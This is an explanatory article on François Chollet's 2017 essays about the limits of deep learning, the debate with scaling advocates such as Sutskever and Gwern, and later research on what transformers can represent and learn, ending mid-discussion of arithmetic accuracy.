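# Chollet's 2017 essays on the limits of deep learning and the dispute with scaling advocates

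## Chollet's argument in the two essays of July 2017

In July 2017 François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher at Google, published two essays on the limits of deep learning. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, a mathematical function made of many stacked layers. Chollet argued that such networks handle only cases close to their training examples, that they cannot reason however much data they receive, and that researchers would have to combine them with automatically generated programs. Other researchers held that bigger networks and more data would supply the missing abilities. The two sides disagreed about what a trained network can compute, and Chollet's predictions were specific enough to check against later events.

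Chollet published *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) on the Keras Blog on 17 July, and its sequel, *The future of deep learning*, the next day. Both essays carry his signature and the date May 2017, and both come from chapter 9, the last chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2017), which Manning published that December. A post on the forum of fast.ai, an organization that teaches deep learning, linked to each essay on the day it appeared. The post, *The limitations (and the future) of deep learning* (2017), called the passage on local and extreme generalization "inspiring".

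Chollet knew the methods he criticized well. In 2015 he released Keras, a free library that lets a programmer build a neural network in a few lines of Python, and it quickly became one of the most popular tools in the field. The author note on O'Reilly's page for the book lists his research interests as computer vision and applying machine learning to formal reasoning, which includes getting machines to prove theorems.

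The opening chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, in Manning's 2017 early-access edition, lists what deep learning had achieved by then: near-human image classification, speech recognition and handwriting transcription, better machine translation and web search, and superhuman play at Go. Most of these are perception tasks or close to them. Chollet warned readers against the short-term hype and expected believable dialogue systems and human-level language understanding to stay elusive "for a long time". But he also expected the field to make a lot more progress, and said deep learning might one day help people do science and develop software.

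### What a deep network does

Suppose the task is to read a handwritten digit. The program first turns the picture into a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid. A layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

output = max(0, Wx + b)

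Here x is the input list, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. In an example from a later edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, one layer turns the 784 numbers into 512, and a second layer, with a slightly different last step, turns the 512 into ten probabilities, one for each digit. After training on 60,000 labeled digits, this small network classifies about 97.8% of new digits correctly.

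The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose one weight is 0.3 and the loss is 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.35 increases the loss to 0.6, while lowering it to 0.25 reduces the loss to 0.4, so the weight should go down. Testing every weight this way would take far too long, so gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for all the weights at once, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the slopes, layer by layer. The method depends on a small change in a weight making a small, predictable change in the loss, so it has no slope to follow in a program whose behavior jumps when one symbol changes.

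Chollet argues that a network trained this way can handle a digit it has never seen because of how the data is structured. A 28-by-28 picture with 256 shades of gray can take 256 to the power of 784 forms, far more than there are atoms in the universe, and nearly all of them look like static. Real digits fill a tiny, connected region of that space. One can morph any digit into any other through small steps, and every picture on the way still looks more or less like pen strokes. A smooth region like this, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, is called a manifold. Chollet extends the idea to faces, voices and language in the same textbook's chapter on the fundamentals of machine learning.

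Chollet compares deep learning to uncrumpling a ball of paper. The ball is the input data, made of a red sheet and a blue sheet crumpled together, and each sheet is a class that the network must tell apart. Each layer makes one simple movement, as fingers might, and together these movements smooth the ball until the sheets separate cleanly. A new example then falls between old ones on a sheet, and the network can answer by interpolation, blending what it learned from the neighboring examples. Interpolation follows the surface of the paper rather than a straight line through the ball, which is why it works better than averaging the pixels of two digits, which usually doesn't produce a digit. It also depends on having neighboring examples, so the network has little to blend where the training data is sparse.

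### Why more layers and more data would not help

From this geometry the first Keras Blog essay draws a general conclusion about the limits of the method. The argument has four steps:

1. A deep network is a chain of simple transformations that carries points from one space to another. Gradient descent can train it only if the whole chain is smooth and continuous, which Chollet calls "a significant constraint".
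2. Training succeeds only where a learnable continuous transformation from inputs to outputs exists, and where the examples sample the inputs and outputs densely.
3. Most programs do not meet these conditions. For some tasks no network of practical size does the job. For others one exists, but training cannot find it, because the transformation is far too complex or the right data are not available.
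4. Deeper networks and bigger training sets will therefore "only superficially palliate" the problem.

Chollet's argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which he asserts without a proof or an experiment. The step combines a claim about what a network can represent with a claim about what training can find, and the two require different evidence. In his summary he emphasizes representation, saying the "more fundamental problem" is that deep learning models are "very limited in what they can represent". The choice matters for step 4 because if a network fails at a task only for lack of the right data, more data would solve the problem. The conclusion that scale will not help therefore requires one of the other obstacles, and one of these, "practical size", is a limit that rises with each faster generation of chips.

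Chollet tied the argument to tasks that anyone could later test:

- Take hundreds of thousands, "even millions", of descriptions of software features written by product managers, each paired with the code that engineers wrote to meet it. A deep learning model trained on them still could not read a description and "generate the appropriate codebase".
- Anything that requires reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, is out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". So are long-term planning and "algorithmic-like data manipulation".
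- Even learning a sorting algorithm with a deep network is "tremendously difficult".
- Networks shown anything that deviates from their training data "will break in the most absurd ways".

These claims differ in strength. Chollet claims only that sorting is difficult for deep learning. His passage on reasoning first refers to "current deep learning techniques" and then drops the word "current", so a defender and a critic can read its scope differently. The codebase claim is the hardest to soften because it specifies the task and the kind and amount of data. But Chollet had in mind a model that would "simply read" the description and produce the code in one mapping from input to output. Software that drafts code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again does something different, even with a neural network at its center.

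### Local and extreme generalization

Chollet distinguished between what he called local generalization and extreme generalization. Local generalization is the ability to handle new inputs that stay very close to past data, and he credited deep networks with only this ability. Extreme generalization is the ability to adapt to radically new situations "using very little data or even no new data at all". He argued that people can do this because they have abstract models of the world, which they can use to work through situations they have never met. For example, they can picture a horse wearing jeans or think about what they would do if they won the lottery.

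One of Chollet's two main examples is a flight to the moon. A deep network that had to learn the launch settings for a rocket would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to cover the range of possible settings densely, whereas engineers work out the physics and land the rocket in one or a few attempts. In the other example, a network steering a human body through a city would need many thousands of fatal accidents to learn that cars are dangerous, while a person learns to cross the street without any. In a new city, the network would have to relearn most of what it knew.

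The rocket comparison is uneven because the engineers begin with centuries of written physics, while the network begins only with data from launches. Chollet could fairly reply that people first had to produce that physics, which required the power of abstraction he had in mind. Still, the example does not show what a network might do if its training data included the physics.

He put the same point more simply in an early 2018 interview with TOPBOTS, an AI publication, using the example of captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from bots. A network trained on one style of distortion can beat humans at reading it, but if someone invents a new distortion, people will still read the letters and the network will fail, whatever the size of its training set. In the same interview, Chollet conceded that more data would give better models and better products, probably superhuman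 ones on narrow tasks. He denied only that "way more layers and a lot more data" would produce the generality of a human mind.

The first essay cites adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, as evidence that networks do not understand what they classify. In its example, changing the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly in the direction that raises the network's score for "gibbon" makes the network classify the picture as a gibbon, although a person sees no difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already traced the effect to simple arithmetic. When a model multiplies n inputs by weights and adds up the products, shifting every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total increases it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε is 0.007, m is 0.01 and n is 100,000,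 the total rises by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

This is good evidence that networks and people differ in which images they treat as alike. It is weaker evidence about deep networks in particular, because Goodfellow and colleagues showed that linear classifiers, which have no depth, fail in the same way. They also cut one digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such images in its training, though the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

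Chollet wrote that people readily see minds in things, so that a smiley face drawn on a rock makes the rock seem happy. For the same reason, when a network captions a photograph correctly, they assume that it understands the photograph. In his view it has no understanding "in any human sense", because human understanding grows out of having a body and senses. He thought the deeper difference was in the kind of representation, since a network maps stimulus directly to response while a person uses abstract models.

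### Models that are more like programs

The second Keras Blog essay sketches how machines might learn programs, an obvious remedy if the trouble is that most programs do not fit into a smooth geometric mapping. Chollet warned at the start that the post was "completely speculative" and that he did not expect its predictions to prove entirely right. It is therefore fairer to judge him by the first essay's unqualified claims about what networks cannot do than by the details of this plan.

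The first essay was mostly about networks that learn from human-labeled examples. In the second, before setting out the plan, Chollet extended the argument to all machine learning. This includes self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without human labels by predicting one part of its data from another, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. "It is not fundamentally important where your labels come from," he wrote. The 2017 argument therefore can't be defended as being only about human-labeled data. It also covers large language models, which get most of their training by predicting text and much of the rest from rewards.

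Chollet's plan starts from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed the result of each step into the next. He granted that these have "slightly less limitations" than networks that run straight from input to output, because they apply a geometric transformation repeatedly inside a loop. He still thought them extremely limited, because each step is a smooth transformation and passes only a point in a continuous space to the next. The concession is small, but it means that a network's limits depend on repetition and memory as well as smoothness. His second reason would not apply to a network that looped and also wrote down its intermediate results as discrete symbols.

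Chollet wanted to go much further than one fixed loop. He imagined networks that could use "if" branches, "while" loops, new variables, sorting, lists, graphs, and disk storage as long-term memory. Such a model would combine geometric parts, for intuition and pattern recognition, with algorithmic parts, for reasoning and search. He saw an early example in AlphaGo, the Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, in which learned networks evaluate positions and suggest moves while a search procedure written by programmers explores the possible continuations. He suggested that future systems might learn the search procedure too.

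The field he expected to "take off in a big way" was program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The specification is often just a few pairs of inputs and outputs. A feature of Microsoft Excel named FlashFill works this way, and the University of Oregon's lecture slides on *Program Synthesis* illustrate it with telephone numbers:

| Input | Desired output |
|---|---|
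| 1 425 235 7654 | 425-235-7654 |
| 510.220.5586 | 510-220-5586 |
| (425)-706-7709 | 425-706-7709 |

A synthesizer tries out combinations of small text operations. "Replace every dot with a hyphen" fits only the middle row. "Keep the last ten digits and put hyphens after the third and the sixth" fits all three, so the search can stop. This program also handles numbers punctuated with slashes or stars, which appear in none of the examples. A network would need densely sampled examples to learn this, but the synthesizer needed only three, and that is what attracts Chollet to programs.

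The right program is hard to find because there are already about ten trillion possible programs with twenty building blocks and ten steps, and there is no gradient to guide the search. In *Program Synthesis*, a survey published six days before Chollet's first essay, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) call the problem the "holy grail" of computer science and list the enormous search space and the ambiguity of what a user wants among its inherent difficulties. A handful of examples rarely determines a single program. For instance, deleting a leading 1 and keeping the last ten digits give the same result on every row above, but different results on a number with a foreign country code.

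Neural networks were already being used in program synthesis by then. *RobustFill*, which appeared in March 2017, took up FlashFill's task and compared networks that write a program with networks that produce the output text directly. Chollet expected a hybrid approach in which researchers would generate neural networks with loops and other algorithmic primitives built in. He thought this "should be far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Later events could test this forecast more directly than any other in the second essay, because he had specified which of two approaches would be easier. He also expected a wave of renewed interest in program synthesis within "the next few years".

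Programs with branches and stored data are mostly not smooth, so gradient descent cannot train them end to end. Chollet therefore predicted that backpropagation would no longer be the only training method. Gradient descent would still tune the smooth parts of a model, while another search method, such as a genetic algorithm that mutates and selects candidates, would assemble the whole. He also predicted that machines would take over designing network architectures, which engineers in 2017 did largely by hand.

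The last part of Chollet's plan is a shared library. Engineers download existing solutions to common problems, such as fetching a web page, instead of writing them again, and Chollet wanted learning systems to share solutions in the same way. A system that developed similar subroutines for several tasks would create a general version and store it for use in later tasks, a process he equated with abstraction. As evidence that sharing helps, he cited ordinary neural networks. A model trained to translate both English into German and French into Italian does better on each pair than a model trained on that pair alone. Given a new task, the full system would assemble a model from tested parts using very little data, and so reach extreme generalization. Chollet wrote that such a system could be regarded as an artificial general intelligence, but that nobody should expect a robot apocalypse to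 follow.

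## The case that scale would be enough

Chollet's argument depended on the claim that gradient descent can find only a narrow class of smooth programs. Researchers who expected more of deep learning mostly accepted his description of training. They disagreed about how much a trained network can compute, and about how far data and computing power would carry it. Their view is really three separate claims:

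- A deep network can learn an algorithm, such as a procedure for sorting or addition, from suitable data.
- Scale alone will produce general intelligence, because simple networks will acquire reasoning as their size, data and computing power grow. This is the scaling hypothesis.
- Deep learning will produce general intelligence once researchers combine it with search, tools and further learning on the problem at hand.

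Someone can believe that networks learn algorithms and still doubt that scale alone is enough. The claim about search and tools resembles Chollet's plan, although he expected systems to rely heavily on program synthesis.

"Maximalist" is mostly a critics' word for people who think scale alone would be enough. The philosopher Raphaël Millière criticizes "scaling maximalism" in the interview *Raphael Milliere on generalization and scaling maximalism*. The psychologist Gary Marcus prefers to attack a slogan, and in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* he describes the campaign he began in March 2022 against the idea that scaling language models would lead to general intelligence.

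### Early support for Chollet

Chollet's argument persuaded some readers at once. The day after the first essay appeared, the blogger aqsalose (2017) wrote in *Link* that its geometric explanation showed what kinds of program a network could not learn. The blogger had been speculating about how abstract a network's features might become, and now thought some of that speculation was misguided.

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus's January 2018 paper, makes a broader case against deep learning and opens with a remark Chollet made on 18 December 2017. Chollet said that on most problems deep learning had transformed, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus thanked Chollet for comments on the paper and reached a similar conclusion, that general intelligence would require other techniques as well. But the only examples in Chollet's remark were vision and speech.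 Networks were already close to human accuracy on some of those tasks, so slower gains there were weak evidence of what larger networks might do with language.

### Training as a search for programs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, had argued for large networks since his years at Google. In an interview from that time, O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he said that a very large and deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed", provided that some setting of its weights solves the problem. He made this case for perception tasks, where Chollet also thought deep learning worked well.

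Sutskever's slides for a machine learning course at Toronto, in *Overview* (Guerzhoy and Sutskever, 2016), went further. They compare methods by what they can compute and whether a machine can learn them. Python is powerful, but no learning algorithm can produce Python code from many examples of its inputs and outputs. Logistic regression, in effect a single-layer network, is learnable but weak. Deep networks are both powerful and learnable. A single neuron can approximate a logical operation such as "and" or "or", so a combination of neurons can perform any computation.

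In November 2017, four months after Chollet's essays, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published "Software 2.0", which applied a similar idea to engineering. According to O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0*, Karpathy argued that software development was at the start of a profound change, after decades of programmers telling machines what to do one instruction at a time. In Software 2.0, they would collect examples of the behavior they wanted, and training would find the weights that produce it. The essay is relevant to Chollet's claims because it treats a trained network as a program. It does not answer them, since it is about how people build software and does not establish which programs training can find.

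Sutskever (2018) gave the fullest version of the argument in an MIT lecture, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. He started from the theorem that the shortest program reproducing a set of data also gives the best possible predictions, because it has captured every regularity in the data. Nobody can search for that program efficiently, because the behavior of programs does not change smoothly, an obstacle Chollet had also pointed to. Sutskever concluded that researchers should search for small circuits instead, and that backpropagation already does this. On this view, a 50-layer network is a parallel computer that runs for 50 steps, enough for "quite a bit of reasoning".

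Sutskever's example was sorting, which Chollet had called tremendously difficult for a deep network to learn. Sutskever said that a modest network with two hidden layers can learn to sort a list of numbers, even though computer scientists usually teach that parallel sorting needs more steps as the list grows. Two layers are enough because each neuron computes more than a simple comparison. He did not describe a training run, so the example is better evidence that such a network exists than that gradient descent readily finds it. He also admitted that circuit search sometimes fails, because one can construct data for which finding the best weights is intractable even in a tiny network. But in practice, he said, researchers try gradient descent "and somehow it works".

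The same lecture offered a partial answer to Chollet's claim that a network in a new city would have to relearn most of what it knew. The answer was meta-learning, which means training a network on many tasks so that it becomes good at picking up new ones. In a 2017 project that Sutskever described, researchers wanted a robot to push a hockey puck to a target after training only in simulation. They varied the friction, masses and sizes of objects without giving the network those values, so it had to work them out from the puck's movements. On the physical robot, it did much better than a network trained in one fixed simulation. The network adapted without retraining, but within a range of conditions that the researchers had prepared, and Sutskever said that the method depends on varying the simulator enough.

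When a student asked Sutskever about language, he said that training bigger and deeper models would go "surprisingly far", and he imagined an impressive model with a thousand layers. But he did not claim that scale alone would be enough, and he thought "some fundamental things" were missing. Researchers train a model and then freeze it, although training is the most general part of the process. He expected another important gain from test-time adaptation, which lets a model train and draw inferences while solving a new problem.

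In an early 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ilya Sutskever said how he thought machines would come to find programs: "you'd train a deep neural network to do it". He conceded that nobody had yet done this well. Chollet instead planned for a search procedure to assemble the networks.

Sutskever pointed to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as proof that networks can reason. Its network plays Go better than 99.9% of people even with the search switched off. Chollet had used AlphaGo to show why a network needs a search procedure beside it. Go is a favorable case, though, because it has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice. Sutskever also said that a network won't learn to reason if its training task doesn't require it. He said he would be impressed by networks writing really good code and proving hard theorems. These tests are similar to the tasks Chollet had said were out of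 reach, programming and the scientific method.

### Sutton and the value of computation

People who think scale alone would be enough often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit cheaper computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs succeeded the same way twenty years later, with learning from self-play added, and statistical methods overtook hand-built rules in speech and vision. In each field, human knowledge helped at first, but later progress came from more computation.

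"The Bitter Lesson" never mentions Chollet, but it supports him in one respect. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep growing with computation, and program synthesis is a form of search. However, the essay weakens Chollet's appeal to networks of "practical size", since that size grows as computation gets cheaper. It also warns against building in human ideas about how minds work. That warning might apply to a sorting routine that engineers supply by hand, but Chollet wanted the system to develop much of its own library.

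### GPT-3 and the scaling curves

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It learned by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet. The essayist Gwern Branwen saw in it the strongest evidence so far for the scaling hypothesis. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, began with the loss, which here measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the loss falls along a predictable curve as computing power grows:

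loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the computation used in training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second for one day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more computation, it gives about 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by roughly a tenth. Gwern had expected the improvement to slow down before models reached 100 billion weights, but GPT-3 was well past that size and the improvement had not slowed.

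The curve predicts the loss but not which abilities a given loss will bring. Gwern admitted this and knew of nobody who could say what a larger model would learn. Gwern also mistakenly wrote in the essay that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall was only about a quarter. If anything, this helps Gwern's case, because the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than Gwern thought.

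GPT-3's most important new ability was learning from the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Given a few examples of a task, it would often answer a new case correctly, although its weights did not change. It could do this with arithmetic, translation, scrambled words and analogies. OpenAI had not designed it for meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Gwern argued that internet text contains so many small tasks that a model gets better at predicting it by learning to pick up tasks quickly.

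Chollet had said that networks need densely sampled examples, so a network that needed only a few seriously challenged his claim. Gwern found a similar pattern in video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and did worse on levels they hadn't seen, while agents trained on thousands began to solve new ones. But a generator had made the old and new levels by the same rules, so solving the new ones falls well short of what Chollet called extreme generalization.

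Gwern thought the standard tests had largely missed GPT-3's most interesting abilities, and suggested that researchers build better ones, possibly similar to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (later called ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles Chollet published in 2019.

### Memorizing answers or learning the rule

Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to reasoning by looking at what a model still has to learn at each stage of training. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to correct its guess for each character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7 bits. Much of the remaining gap comes from rare, difficult cases that a model has to get right to match people, such as whether a character is still alive or whether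 ice cream melts in a freezer.

Sutskever had described an early example of this in the podcast. He and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. When they enlarged it from 500 units to 4,000, one unit began to track whether the reviewer was happy. They theorized that the larger network had no grammar left to learn and could improve further only by picking up meaning.

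Gwern then turned to memorization. A network tends to learn the easiest thing that reduces its loss, which at first is a list of answers. It can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. But there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000 and a trillion pairs below a million, while column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. With enough varied examples, the procedure takes less space than the list, and Gwern expected the network to switch to it during training, perhaps abruptly. The simplest model that predicts the sums accurately then "just is arithmetic". Gwern applied the same reasoning to learning itself, arguing that with enough different tasks in the data, a general method for learning tasks takes less space than storing each one.

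Gwern's argument that extra examples can change the kind of solution a network finds is the most direct challenge to Chollet's claim that more data only covers the problem up. Chollet held that extra examples fill in the space between existing ones. Gwern's argument requires that the network can represent the procedure for solving the task and that gradient descent can reach it, and experiments have to settle both. It also requires training to favor simple solutions. Gwern conjectured that a large network behaves like many small ones whose errors average out.

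Gwern's own figures present a further difficulty, because rare cases contribute almost nothing to the average loss, and long sums are rare in ordinary text. A network could therefore add short numbers correctly, guess at long ones, and still predict text very well. Gwern had similar doubts, including that training might need more text than exists, and had not found the general argument convincing before GPT-3.

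Two years later, Gwern reported in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had still not bent. Chollet had expected automatic design of network architectures to replace engineers' work, but Gwern now considered it a waste of computing power compared with enlarging a standard model. Gwern also predicted that the largest vision models would overcome adversarial examples, a prediction that a note added in 2025 describes as "not yet proven".

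### Chollet's reply

Chollet replies that this evidence largely measures memory. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*, he said that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the line between memorized skills and general intelligence. In *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he says that a language model may solve a familiar kind of problem by retrieving a stored "program template", which he thinks differs from adapting to something new. In his view, ARC-AGI was the only benchmark that tried to separate the two.

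The objection applies well to GPT-3. Translation, word puzzles and analogies all appear on the internet, so the examples in a prompt may only show the model which stored skill to use. But memory of past answers does not explain correct answers to sums that never appeared in the training data. A stored template for solving problems is also itself a program, and in 2017 Chollet had said that most programs could not be expressed as deep learning models. His reply therefore partly retreats from his earlier claim about what networks can represent, and makes the dispute more about whether they can assemble a new program for an unfamiliar task.

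Chollet also said that language models cannot adapt to novelty unless they adjust to the problem as they work on it or run inside a search loop. Sutskever had proposed something similar in 2018, with training and inference on new problems. *An observation on self-play* reports that in December 2024 Sutskever told a conference that the "age of pre-training", the period of progress through ever more training on existing text, had ended.

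## Whether a neural network can represent and learn a program

Chollet attributed the limits of deep networks to their smoothness and gave sorting as one example. A small network with hand-picked weights can sort, so continuity isn't what makes sorting difficult for a network to learn.

### Sorting three numbers

The step in a layer that replaces negative totals with zero has a name, ReLU, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Together with addition and subtraction, it can put two numbers in order:

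min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a = 3 and b = 1, the difference a − b is 2. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the smaller number is 3 − 2 = 1 and the larger is 1 + 2 = 3. If a = 1 and b = 3, the difference is −2, ReLU turns it into 0, and the formulas again give 1 and 3.

Three of these comparisons sort three numbers. If the list is 3, 2, 1, ordering the first two numbers gives 2, 3, 1. Ordering the last two then gives 2, 1, 3, and ordering the first two again gives 1, 2, 3. Each comparison takes one layer, and the number not being compared passes through unchanged because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Every step is continuous, and if an input changes by 0.1, no entry in the sorted list changes by more than 0.1.

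A task that seems to jump is no harder to represent. The 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* gives carrying in addition as an example of step-by-step logic that suits networks badly. The carry does jump from 0 to 1 when a column of digits reaches 10. But columns add up only to whole numbers, so a network can climb from 0 to 1 between 9 and 10, where no input ever falls. If s is the column's total, then:

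carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

For 7 + 8, s is 15 and the carry is 6 − 5 = 1. For 2 + 4, both terms are zero, so the carry is 0. The same method works for any finite table of distinct inputs, because some continuous function always passes through all the required answers.

These formulas show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The network also sorts only three numbers. Sorting ten by the same method would take 45 comparisons, and a network built for ten has no input for an eleventh. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an extract from a 2019 interview, Chollet contrasts a network with a sorting program of "two nested loops", which can process a list of any length. That contrast still holds after the arithmetic above, but it is about loops and list length rather than smoothness.

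### What a transformer computes in one pass

Transformers, the networks behind GPT-3 and most later language models, accept inputs of different lengths. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, gathering information for each position from earlier ones and transforming it. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that because of this design, a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. The circuits have a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

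The proof assumes that each number inside the network has roughly log n bits, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to identify any position in the input, but not to store a long input in one number. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that TC0 leaves out many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. If so, no transformer can exactly solve large systems of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs.

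Sorting is in TC0, because a number's place in the sorted list depends on how many other numbers are smaller, and threshold gates can do all that counting at once. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proved that transformers can solve everything in TC0 if the input comes with enough blank filler symbols. So one idealized transformer, with a single set of weights, could sort lists of any length, provided its numerical precision grew slowly with the length of the list. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that such results depend heavily on precision and depth but hardly at all on the type of attention or the width of the network.

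Harder problems require tracking something that changes. Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Each move acts on the result of the earlier ones, and the order matters. A transformer with a fixed number of layers fails at this task once there are enough moves, unless two classes of problem that experts believe to be different are the same.

How soon this happens depends on the number of layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough to track changes through 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Chollet was right that there is a limit on what a single pass can represent. But the gain from stacking more layers is hard to call superficial, because the limit comes from depth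 and rises quickly as layers are added.

### Chain of thought as a loop

A language model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. When it writes out intermediate steps before answering, each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
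|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more, but still only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem an ordinary program solves in polynomial time |

The last two results assume an idealized form of attention and small changes to the standard design. They do not cover training. Merrill and Sabharwal also thought that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical in the most demanding cases.

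The results are directly relevant to Chollet's concession about loops in the second Keras Blog essay. A chain of thought passes written symbols from one step to the next, rather than only a point in a continuous space, and the model's output determines when the process stops. This resembles the "while" loop and stored variables he wanted to add, but the network inside the loop is an ordinary one. Whether this refutes him depends on whether "deep learning model" means the network alone or the network together with its loop.

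*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, where guessing is right one time in 60. Small transformers trained to write the running result after every move were right every time on sequences of up to 128 moves. Replacing the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance.

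Models that never wrote down steps handled only short sequences. Two-layer models could track about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110, even though their training data had included the correct arrangement at every position. Four-layer models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, never did better than chance.

Larger models also needed written steps, although they used them less reliably. He and colleagues described the same problem in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. Without a chain of thought, no model they tried scored above 3%. A simple lookup at each step would have solved the problem, so the larger model had trouble carrying out a procedure that it could in principle represent.

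### Whether training finds the rule

Chollet had also argued that training might miss a solution even where one exists. He and colleagues found such a case with another set of 60 operations. In theory, a shallow network can get every answer right without writing out steps, but their trained networks got only about a quarter right on sequences of 128 because training did not find that solution.

Training does find the rule in other cases. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, where the total starts again from zero on reaching 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose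 to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, so the answer is 3. The network did this on five circles at once, turning at different speeds, and scored each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form:

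cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the speed of rotation around a circle. Every term reaches its maximum at the right answer, and the terms tend to cancel at wrong answers. When the researchers removed the five speeds from the network, accuracy fell to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved the network's performance.

This solution is both a continuous geometric transformation, as Chollet says all such solutions must be, and an exact rule for whole numbers. As Gwern's argument about memorization had predicted, the network changed from storing answers to using a rule, though only when training also penalized large weights. Chollet could fairly answer that 30% of all possible pairs is a dense sample.

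*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a similar rule for multiplication on such a clock. The networks turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had found no tidy method inside these networks because they had looked for the circles used in addition.

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from a table of sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Each model represented the numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Deleting the helix from GPT-J's internal state did about as much damage as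 deleting the whole state at that point.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by turning these circles like clock hands. They also mention a rival account, in which particular neurons apply rough heuristics. Their accuracy figures are consistent with a mix of the two, since a model that applied the clock method exactly would not get one sum in five wrong.

### The claim about 70% accuracy

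In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it blends nearby examples instead of learning the procedure. He says that state-of-the-art language models that don't pass the sum to a Python program have "about 70% accuracy".

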